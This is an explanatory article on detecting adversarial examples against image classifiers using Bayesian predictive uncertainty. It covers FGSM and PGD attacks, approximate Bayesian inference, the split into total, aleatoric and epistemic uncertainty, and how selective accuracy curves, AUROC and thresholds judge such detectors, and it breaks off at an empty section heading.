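# Using Bayesian predictive uncertainty to detect adversarial examples

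## Adversarial examples, Bayesian networks and the idea of rejecting uncertain inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The standard case is an image that looks the same as the original to a person, but that a neural network now labels as something else, often with high confidence, even though it labelled the original correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep image classifiers in 2013, and many of the defences proposed since then have failed against careful attacks.

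One family of defences tries to detect the classifier's mistakes on adversarial examples instead of preventing them. These defences use Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, rather than the single set of values in an ordinary network, and so give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Since 2017, researchers have proposed refusing to classify inputs with high uncertainty, in the hope of catching adversarial examples.

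### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

Take a clean input $x$ (an ordinary test input that no attacker has changed) with true label $y$, and a loss $L$, the quantity that training pushes down. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without bound as that probability falls towards zero. The attacker pushes the same quantity up. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the problem as

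$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\hat{y}(x+\eta),\, y),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's output and $\eta$ the perturbation. The norm $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once but none by more than $\epsilon$. Strictly, $x+\eta^{*}$ is an adversarial example only if the label really does change. For a network with ordinary training and a large enough $\epsilon$, it nearly always does.

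The limit is a proxy for whether the altered image looks the same to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats it as part of the defender's claim, because calling a model secure is meaningful only for a stated set of perturbations. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Pixel values in an 8-bit image change in steps of 1/255, so the CIFAR-10 limit is eight steps. The MNIST limit is much larger, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used 0.25, points out that each MNIST pixel roughly records ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

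Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can be enough using a linear model, whose score is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. An attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts it from every pixel with a negative one. This moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the score shifts by about 3.9. In a two-class logistic model, that can lower the probability of the right class from 88% to 13%.

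A neural network is not linear, but near $x$ one can treat it as if it were, with the gradient of the loss in the role of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x), y)\right).$$

It costs one gradient computation. For logistic regression the method is exact, and a model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error went to 99% error at $\epsilon = 0.25$. A stronger MNIST network of the time mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These are historical figures, but the confidence matters for detection: a filter that rejected only low output probabilities would have passed most of those mistakes. (The linear explanation is itself in dispute, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along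 random ones. The attack works either way.)

FGSM takes one large step in a direction computed at the starting point, and by the end of the step that direction may no longer be a good one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

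Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection that keeps the perturbation within $\mathcal{S}$. If a pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection clips it back to that limit. A number after the attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD40 takes 40 steps.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from random starting points inside the allowed region. The loss climbed and levelled off after a few steps. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual images, and the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured, without proving it, that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture explains why PGD became the default test and why resisting FGSM alone is now weak evidence of robustness. As described here, PGD and FGSM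 are both white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model, including the parameters needed to compute the gradient.

### How a Bayesian neural network predicts

Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights $w$ and uses it for every prediction. The Bayesian approach begins with a prior distribution $p(w)$ and combines it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ by Bayes' rule, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$. Settings that explain the training labels well, and that the prior does not rule out, receive most of the probability. To predict, one averages over all of them. In practice one averages over a sample:

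$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i).$$

Each $w_i$ is a complete network drawn from the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. One runs the input through all $M$ networks and averages their output probabilities.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the classic illustration of why Bayesian predictive uncertainty helps. A classifier that fits a single curve to data in the middle of a line may output probability 1 far to one side, where there is no data. Many curves that fit the data about equally well spread apart away from the data, so their average is far less certain there.

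Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers studying adversarial examples have used several approximations, four of which are relevant here.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** draws samples by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior density. If run for long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior, so researchers use it as the reference for judging methods that need less computation. HMC itself needs a great deal. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips and noted that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at networks with a few hundred thousand parameters.

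Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and is normally turned off afterwards. **Monte Carlo dropout** leaves it on and passes the input through the network several times, with different units switched off each time. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a related model, a deep Gaussian process, so the results are treated as the outputs of sampled networks. The method needs no change to an existing dropout network, which helps to explain its popularity in early detectors.

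**Mean-field variational inference**, or PSVI (the letters stand for parameter-space variational inference), replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and fits $q$ by optimisation. In the version of Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight gets its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Training minimises

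$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The first term keeps $q$ near the prior and the second keeps it faithful to the data. "Mean-field" means that the weights vary independently of one another under $q$, a convenience that the true posterior has no reason to respect.

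**Function-space variational inference (FSVI)** is motivated by the view that a prior on weights gives very little information about how a network will behave on a given input. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares distributions over the functions the network computes. It penalises the divergence between the fitted distribution and the prior at sampled sets of inputs, using a linear approximation of the network to make the calculation feasible. This lets researchers choose priors that explicitly favour high uncertainty away from the training data. FSVI is the method designed most directly to produce uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which a detector may need.

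Izmailov and colleagues found that methods requiring less computation than HMC gave different predictive distributions, with standard variational inference further off than ensembles of separately trained networks. So when a dropout detector fails, one can always attribute the failure to the approximation rather than to the Bayesian approach. Results with HMC make that explanation much less plausible, at least for small networks.

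### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A detector needs one number per input. The usual choice starts from entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. With $p_i$ for the output of sampled network $i$ and $\bar{p}$ for the average output, the decomposition reads

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

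Total uncertainty, or predictive entropy, is the entropy of the sampled networks' averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual predictions. People interpret it as ambiguity in the data, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 however much one trains. Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. It is large only when the sampled networks' predictions differ.

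The usual citation for this split is *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017). Depeweg and colleagues intended it for choosing which data to collect next and for cautious reinforcement learning, not for security.

Two sampled networks and two classes are enough to see how the measures behave. Suppose the picture shows a cat.

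| Network A (cat/dog) | Network B (cat/dog) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1/99 | 1/99 | 1/99 | about 0.08 bits | about 0.08 bits | 0 |

Two sampled networks give the same average prediction when both output 50/50 as when they predict opposite classes with full confidence. Total uncertainty is therefore the same in both cases, whereas epistemic uncertainty is high only when the networks disagree. If both networks wrongly put 99% on "dog", both measures are near zero. Smith and Gal (2018) note the general reason in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*: entropy is never negative, so epistemic uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty. An attacker who gets all the sampled networks to agree confidently on the wrong label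 therefore evades both measures.

The formula doesn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty its terms are named after. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) considers a two-class model that is completely ignorant, so every class probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Intuitively, all of that uncertainty should be epistemic, but the formula counts 0.28 bits as epistemic and 0.72 as aleatoric. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit only under complete contradiction, as in the cat-and-dog table. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Mutual information may still be useful for a detector, since adversarial examples might produce exactly this conflict. But the result weakens any argument that epistemic uncertainty will be high simply because the model has seen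 nothing like the input.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's counterexample, every training input sits at one point and a hidden coin decides the label at another. The epistemic term at the second point stays at one bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation there removes it. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks can shrink to zero while the true epistemic term stays positive, or can reflect only the scale of the random initial weights. Young lists adversarial-example detection among the uses that depend on such disagreement. The theorems concern ensembles, so they bear less directly on samples from HMC. The entropy split remains the most widely used, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient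 Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which uses a split based on variance instead.

### The rejection rule and the hypothesis behind it

With a score $s(x)$, either total or epistemic uncertainty, and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is short:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{the predicted label} & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau,\\ \text{reject} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau. \end{cases}$$

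A rejected input might go to a person for a decision. Lowering $\tau$ raises the rejection rate, the fraction of inputs on which the model declines to predict. Researchers commonly judge the rule by selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the inputs the model accepts. The rule does not test for attacks specifically, so it also rejects clean inputs that are blurred or ambiguous, and each of these rejections leaves a user without the model's prediction.

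One can apply the same rule to an ordinary network, using the entropy of its single output. With only one network, there are no other predictions to compare, so the epistemic term is always zero and total uncertainty equals aleatoric uncertainty. Anything a Bayesian detector adds must therefore come from differences among the sampled networks.

A hypothesis about geometry gives a reason to expect those differences to be useful. Almost none of the possible arrangements of pixels look like a photograph. The ones that do are thought to lie on a thin curved surface within the space of all arrangements, called the manifold of natural images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued that moving along the manifold can change what an image truly depicts. An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the true label, so they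 concluded that it must push the image off the manifold, into regions where the classifier has had no training data and can only extrapolate.

Smith and Gal propose using a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty as a substitute for distance from the manifold. If adversarial images lie off the manifold, one could detect them by measuring that distance, but distance in pixels matches human perception badly, and models of the density of natural images were hard to scale. Far from the training data, the posterior leaves the classifier's weights poorly determined, so the sampled networks should diverge and uncertainty should rise. Rejecting inputs based on epistemic uncertainty should cause fewer false alarms than using total uncertainty, because an ambiguous but genuine digit has high total uncertainty but lies near the manifold, where epistemic uncertainty should stay low.

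The inference that Feinman and colleagues draw is an intuition rather than a proof, because an unchanged label does not by itself show that an image has left the manifold. Thickening the stroke of a handwritten 3, for example, also leaves its label unchanged, and the result is still a natural 3. Feinman and colleagues also describe a possible case in which the adversarial image falls into a "pocket" close to the region of the wrong class and is very hard to detect.

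An input can also lie off the manifold without making the classifier uncertain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. They argue that modelling epistemic uncertainty does not fix this. They study images from other sources and unseen classes, with no attacker involved. Adversarial images seem harder to detect, because the attacker deliberately searches for misleading features.

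An old observation also casts doubt on the whole plan. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often mislabel the same adversarial example, and that averaging models did not significantly reduce the vulnerability. If such different networks make their mistakes together, networks sampled from a single posterior may well do so too, as in the 99% "dog" case.

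The hypothesis does have some support. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks sampled with HMC did well at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution, even though their accuracy dropped sharply under distribution shift. So Bayesian uncertainty does respond to some kinds of unusual input, but we can't tell from the geometry whether that includes adversarial examples. An attacker may also target the uncertainty as well as the label. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) does this by altering images to raise or lower predictive entropy.

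The remaining empirical questions are whether the rule rejects adversarial examples more often than clean inputs, and whether using total or epistemic uncertainty as the score makes a difference.

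## Reading a selective accuracy curve

A selective accuracy curve shows how a detector ranks inputs, and so whether it rejects adversarial examples before clean ones. To plot it, one rejects more and more of a test set, starting with the most uncertain inputs, and measures the accuracy on what remains. Feng and colleagues judged Bayesian detectors this way. Smith and Gal reported AUROC instead, so comparing their findings requires understanding both measures.

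### Building the curve

A selective accuracy curve plots the selective accuracy $A(r)$ against the rejected fraction $r$. To compute $A(r)$, we sort the test inputs by the classifier's uncertainty, reject the most uncertain fraction $r$, and measure the fraction of the remaining inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

Suppose a test set contains four clean images that the classifier labels correctly (C) and four adversarial images that it gets wrong (A), and their order from most to least uncertain is A A C A C C A C. With no rejections, accuracy is 4/8, or 50%. Rejecting the first two images removes two mistakes and leaves 4 right out of 6, or 67%. Rejecting four leaves C C A C, or 75%. Rejecting six leaves A C, and accuracy drops back to 50%. This drop comes from a single adversarial image on which the classifier was very certain. The right-hand end of the curve also depends on few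 inputs in real tests. With 10,000 test images, the value at a 99% rejection rate depends on 100 of them.

A selective accuracy curve depends only on the order of the scores, so entropy gives the same curve in bits as in any other unit. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue that the usual calibration methods, which adjust a model's confidence to match its real accuracy, do little for selective accuracy because they rescale the scores but rarely reorder them. Switching from total to epistemic uncertainty can also help a detector only if it orders the inputs better.

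The standard test set for detection is half clean and half attacked, so at $r = 0$ the curve starts at the average of the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack. In the ideal case, where the classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked one wrong, the curve starts at 50%.

### Three reference curves and their areas

A perfect detector rejects all the adversarial inputs before any clean ones. After it has rejected a fraction $r \le 0.5$ of the test set, the remaining $1-r$ still includes the half that the model classifies correctly, so accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$. Accuracy reaches 1 at $r = 0.5$ and stays there.

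A detector that ranks inputs at random removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so accuracy stays at 0.5.

The worst possible detector rejects all the clean inputs first. Correct answers then fall to $0.5-r$ of all inputs, and accuracy is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$ until $r = 0.5$, where it reaches 0 and remains there.

| Rejection rate | Perfect detector | Random detector | Clean inputs rejected first |
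|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Area under the whole curve | 84.7% | 50% | 15.3% |

The areas come from integrating the formulas. For the perfect detector,

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 \;=\; 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \;\approx\; 0.847,$$

and for the worst one,

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr \;=\; 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \;\approx\; 0.153.$$

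*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) derives an equivalent result. It plots the error rate on accepted inputs (the selective risk) against the fraction accepted (the coverage), which is the same curve flipped vertically and horizontally. For a classifier with overall error $e$, the smallest possible area under this flipped curve is approximately $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. For $e = 0.5$ this is 0.153, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.847 again.

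Feng and colleagues summarise each curve by its average selective accuracy (ASA), computed at rejection rates from 0% to 99% in steps of 1%. They give its limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, and describe the perfect curve as rising linearly from 50% to 100%. Those limits are the areas under straight lines, but the actual curves bend because each rejection also reduces the number of inputs in the denominator. At $r = 0.25$, a perfect detector reaches only 66.7%, whereas a straight line would be at 75%. The worst curve stays above its straight line. The exact limits are 84.4% and 15.6% when averaged over the 100 rejection rates, which differ slightly from the values given by integration.

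Their own measurements fit the exact formula. They do not make this comparison themselves; it is calculated here from their published accuracies. In a test of what they call semantic shift, half of the images came from the classifier's usual dataset and half from a different one, on which every label was wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for adversarial inputs, except that real classifiers also make some mistakes on their usual images. If the curve starts at accuracy $a$, perfect ranking gives an accuracy of $a/(1-r)$ up to $r = 1-a$ and 1 after that, as Rabanser and Papernot also write it. The area under this curve is $a(1-\ln a)$.

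The highest ASA in the semantic-shift test was 84.17%, from a network with 99.27% accuracy on MNIST. Perfect ranking would give that network 84.15% on the grid, and the difference is within the reported error of 0.03. The lowest ASA was 15.15%, from a network with 92.58% accuracy on FashionMNIST, after an attack on its uncertainty about the foreign images. If that network had rejected all of its usual images before any foreign one, its ASA would have been about 14.4% with its mistakes scattered at random among the usual images, and about 15.5% with those mistakes rejected first. The two scores therefore look like perfect ranking and nearly complete failure. Comparing them with limits of 87.5% and 12.5% would make each seem about three points away from its extreme.

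### What the slope means

Rejecting a batch of inputs raises accuracy exactly when the batch contains a higher share of mistakes than the set it came from. A rising curve means mistakes are concentrated among the uncertain inputs. A flat curve means uncertainty carries no information about mistakes, and a falling curve means the classifier is more certain when it is wrong. On the half-and-half mix, a falling curve usually means the detector is rejecting clean inputs and keeping attacked ones, which is worse than having no detector.

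Feng and colleagues expect a successful detector to have a steadily rising curve. A rising curve does not show that a detector can find attacks, however, because selective accuracy measures all classification mistakes, whether or not an attack caused them. Geifman and colleagues plotted the curve for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, with no adversarial examples in the test set. They used the network's highest output probability as the confidence score. Rejecting the half of the images with the lowest scores raised accuracy from about 71% to about 94%.

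The same effect can make a useless detector look useful. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of clean inputs right and every adversarial input wrong, so the curve starts at 40%. Suppose also that it is most uncertain about its clean mistakes and ranks all other inputs at random. Rejecting the clean mistakes, which are 10% of the mix, raises accuracy to $0.4/0.9$, or 44%. Yet a random adversarial input would have a higher uncertainty score than a random clean one only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

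Weak attacks also make the curve harder to read. They leave some attacked inputs correctly labelled, and a user who only wants correct answers gains nothing from rejecting those inputs. Those inputs also raise the whole curve, so an ASA is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. For one network under FGSM, Feng and colleagues report an ASA of 88.5%, above their stated maximum, because the network still labelled 42% of the attacked images correctly. Its curve started at 71%, so random rejection would have scored 71% and perfect ranking about 95%.

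Detectors with the same rejection rate can also reject different fractions of the clean inputs. At $r = 0.1$ on the ideal mix, a perfect detector rejects none of them, a random one rejects 10%, and the worst one rejects 20%. Someone running a detector has to choose a threshold before seeing any attacks, but the threshold at each point on the curve depends on the attacked inputs' scores.

### The curve when attacks are rare

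Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold without reference to the mix. The true positive rate $t$ is the fraction of adversarial inputs that it rejects, and the false positive rate $f$ is the fraction of clean inputs that it rejects. Let $\pi$ be the adversarial share of all inputs. The rejection rate is then

$$r = \pi t + (1-\pi) f.$$

If the classifier gets all clean inputs right and all adversarial ones wrong, the correct answers that survive make up $(1-\pi)(1-f)$ of all inputs and the surviving mistakes $\pi(1-t)$, so

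$$A = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-t)}.$$

Sweeping the threshold from high to low traces the whole selective accuracy curve. Accuracy is above its initial value of $1-\pi$ exactly when $t > f$, that is, when the detector rejects a larger fraction of adversarial inputs than of clean ones. If the classifier got some clean inputs wrong or some adversarial inputs right, finding the accuracy would also require knowing how uncertain it was on those inputs.

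If 1% of inputs are adversarial instead of 50%, the perfect curve starts at 99% and reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 0.01. The random curve stays at 99%. The worst curve is $(0.99-r)/(1-r)$, which is still 98.7% at $r = 0.25$ and 98.0% at $r = 0.5$, and falls sharply only when almost all inputs have been rejected. The areas under the perfect, random and worst curves are 99.995%, 99% and 94.4%. On a plot with a vertical axis from 0 to 100%, the perfect and worst curves would be nearly indistinguishable over the left half, even though the worst detector has rejected about half of the clean images and no adversarial ones by $r = 0.5$.

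For example, a good but imperfect detector might reject 80% of adversarial inputs and 5% of clean ones.

| | Half of inputs adversarial | 1% of inputs adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no rejection | 50% | 99% |
| Rejection rate | 42.5% | 5.75% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 82.6% | 99.8% |
| Adversarial share of rejected inputs | 94% | 14% |

The detector and the threshold are the same in both columns. Out of 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are adversarial, the detector catches 80 attacks, misses 20 and rejects 495 clean inputs. If a person checks every rejected input, about six out of seven will turn out to be clean.

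The half-and-half mix of clean and adversarial inputs is reasonable for an experiment because it makes differences between detectors easy to see. But the accuracies on such a curve don't predict accuracy in use, because attackers decide the share of adversarial inputs and nobody knows it in advance.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical grading, where about 70% of the test cases had the lowest grade. A policy that refuses every case from the rarer grades is unsafe even though its accuracy is high.

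### AUROC and scores at a fixed threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial input has a higher uncertainty score than a random clean one, so it does not depend on the share of inputs that are adversarial. The eight-image example has 16 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. The adversarial image has the higher score in 12 of them, so AUROC is 0.75.

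AUROC does not depend on the proportion of adversarial inputs, so it can hide low precision, which is the adversarial share of rejected inputs. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) uses AUROC but notes that it is not ideal when the numbers of adversarial and clean inputs differ greatly, and suggests precision–recall curves as an alternative. The detector in the table had a precision of 14%, although its true positive rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 5% would look respectable on a ROC plot.

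A person running a detector uses one threshold, probably one that rejects few clean inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) therefore ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the full ROC curve. They warn against reporting only the fraction of inputs that a detector classifies correctly. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it catches many attacks with no false alarms, but much less useful if it rejects many natural images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that researchers should report the accuracy on clean data of any defence that refuses inputs, and that in some applications a defence can't refuse images that are merely noisy.

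The threshold can be set using only clean data. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) do this for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They sort the scores of $n$ clean calibration images and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate. With 999 images and a 1% target, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. This keeps the false positive rate to about 1% whatever the attacker does, as long as later clean inputs resemble the calibration images.

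*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) uses a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty to detect attacks on radar images. It sets its threshold on a validation set that is half adversarial, choosing the threshold with the highest true positive rate among those that keep false positives within a limit. Lowering a threshold can never reduce the true positive rate, so the limit on false positives almost entirely determines the choice, and clean images alone would have given nearly the same threshold.

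Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a strict measure of how often the whole system succeeds at a fixed threshold. The system succeeds on a test image $x$ with label $y$ only if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if for every altered image $\hat{x}$ within the perturbation limit it either outputs $y$ or rejects. The fraction of test images that meet both conditions is the robust accuracy with detection. Because rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure, a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

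No experiment can try every $\hat{x}$, so researchers substitute the strongest attack they have, and the result is only as good as that attack. When a paper gives error rates instead, Tramèr uses the bound

$$\text{robust error with detection} \;\le\; \text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{clean error},$$

where the false negative rate is $1-t$. One published CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection, if the attack used was really the worst one, would be at least 56%. The bound is pessimistic, since one image can fail in two ways and count twice. Tramèr found that a single AUROC figure gives no useful bound at all.

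An invented pair of detectors shows why, and how far the scores can disagree. Both face the ideal half-and-half mix.

- Detector A is more uncertain about 90% of adversarial inputs than about any clean input, but the other 10% fool it completely and get the lowest uncertainty of all.
- Detector B is more uncertain about 10% of clean inputs than about any adversarial input, and ranks the other 90% of clean inputs as the most certain of all.

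| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the selective accuracy curve | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| True positives at 1% false positives | 90% | 0% |
| True positives at 10% false positives | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy with detection, at 1% false positives | at least 89% | 0% |

A and B have the same AUROC, but B's ASA is 13 points higher. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, A detects nine attacks in ten and B detects none, because every input B rejects is one of its odd clean ones. If the user can tolerate a false positive rate of 10%, B is again the better detector. Feng and colleagues call AUROC and ASA incomparable, which is true of the single numbers because neither determines the other. The curves are more closely related, since in the ideal case the formula for $A$ turns any ROC curve into a selective accuracy curve.

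### Criticism of area-based scores

Detector A's low area comes from its few confident mistakes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes out the weight that each mistake receives in the area under the risk–coverage curve, usually called AURC, which for practical purposes is one minus the ASA. Number $N$ inputs from most to least confident. A mistake at position $i$ adds

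$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to the area. With 100 inputs, a mistake on the most confident one costs 5.2 percentage points, a mistake at position 51 costs 0.7, and a mistake on the least confident costs 0.01.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this a defect and says that areas under accuracy–rejection curves share it. On CIFAR-10, the paper compared the total uncertainty of a Monte Carlo dropout network with the confidence score of a network that had learned when to abstain. The abstaining network was more accurate and ranked its mistakes better, yet the dropout network had the better AURC. The abstaining network made 446 mistakes, and a handful of very confident ones were mainly responsible for its worse AURC. Both networks made their confident mistakes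 on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

The heavy weight on confident mistakes comes from averaging over rejection rates like 95%, where a single mistake is a large share of the few inputs left. Hardly anyone would run a classifier at such rates. One could defend the weight in a security setting, since no sensible threshold will catch a confident mistake, but it wasn't chosen for that reason.

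Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with the fraction of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. The area under that curve, AUGRC, satisfies

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\, a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy without rejection and $\text{AUROC}_f$ measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. The most confident mistake now counts only about twice as much as a middling one. (With a fixed denominator the ideal curves really are straight lines, and a perfect detector on the half-and-half mix scores exactly 12.5%, lower being better.) When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

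Area scores also reward networks that were accurate to begin with. Geifman and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the area of the best possible curve, but Traub and colleagues report that later work showed the corrected score still depends on accuracy. This affects detection tests less than most tests, because every network that is accurate on clean inputs starts close to 50% accuracy under an attack that nearly always succeeds.

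AURC also ignores how serious each mistake is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes much more serious mistakes at the same positions in the ranking, and that the system whose mistakes do more harm overall can even have the better AURC. A selective accuracy curve also counts a successful attack and an ordinary mistake on a blurred photograph equally.

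The usual argument for reporting the area under the curve is that it does not depend on one arbitrary threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* also calls a policy with a low area under the risk curve consistently safe at any coverage, but an average can't guarantee that, as Detector B shows. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to two scores with separate thresholds, on test sets that mix ordinary inputs with inputs from outside the training distribution. In principle, the two scores could be total and epistemic uncertainty. However, the method keeps the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each coverage, so the result is an optimistic bound, and someone choosing thresholds in advance should expect higher risk.

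AUGRC adds nothing to $\text{AUROC}_f$ when comparing total with epistemic uncertainty on a single network. Both scores are paired with the same predictions, so $a$ is the same and the formula ranks them exactly as $\text{AUROC}_f$ does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this observation about two scores from one predictor and reports AUROC together with results at a chosen operating point. In one of its comparisons, one score was better over the whole curve while the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear. A claim that epistemic uncertainty detects attacks better than total uncertainty is therefore most convincing when it holds at several low false positive rates as well as on average.

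## Mathematical arguments for and against epistemic uncertainty

Smith and Gal argue for using epistemic rather than total uncertainty because ambiguous but genuine images should set off false alarms only when the detector uses total uncertainty. They suspect that earlier researchers missed this problem because their tests included too few such images.

The advantage of epistemic over total uncertainty depends on how many clean inputs are ambiguous. A test set of clearly written digits contains few that a detector using total uncertainty could reject by mistake, so switching to epistemic uncertainty would gain little.

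### Testing the ambiguity argument

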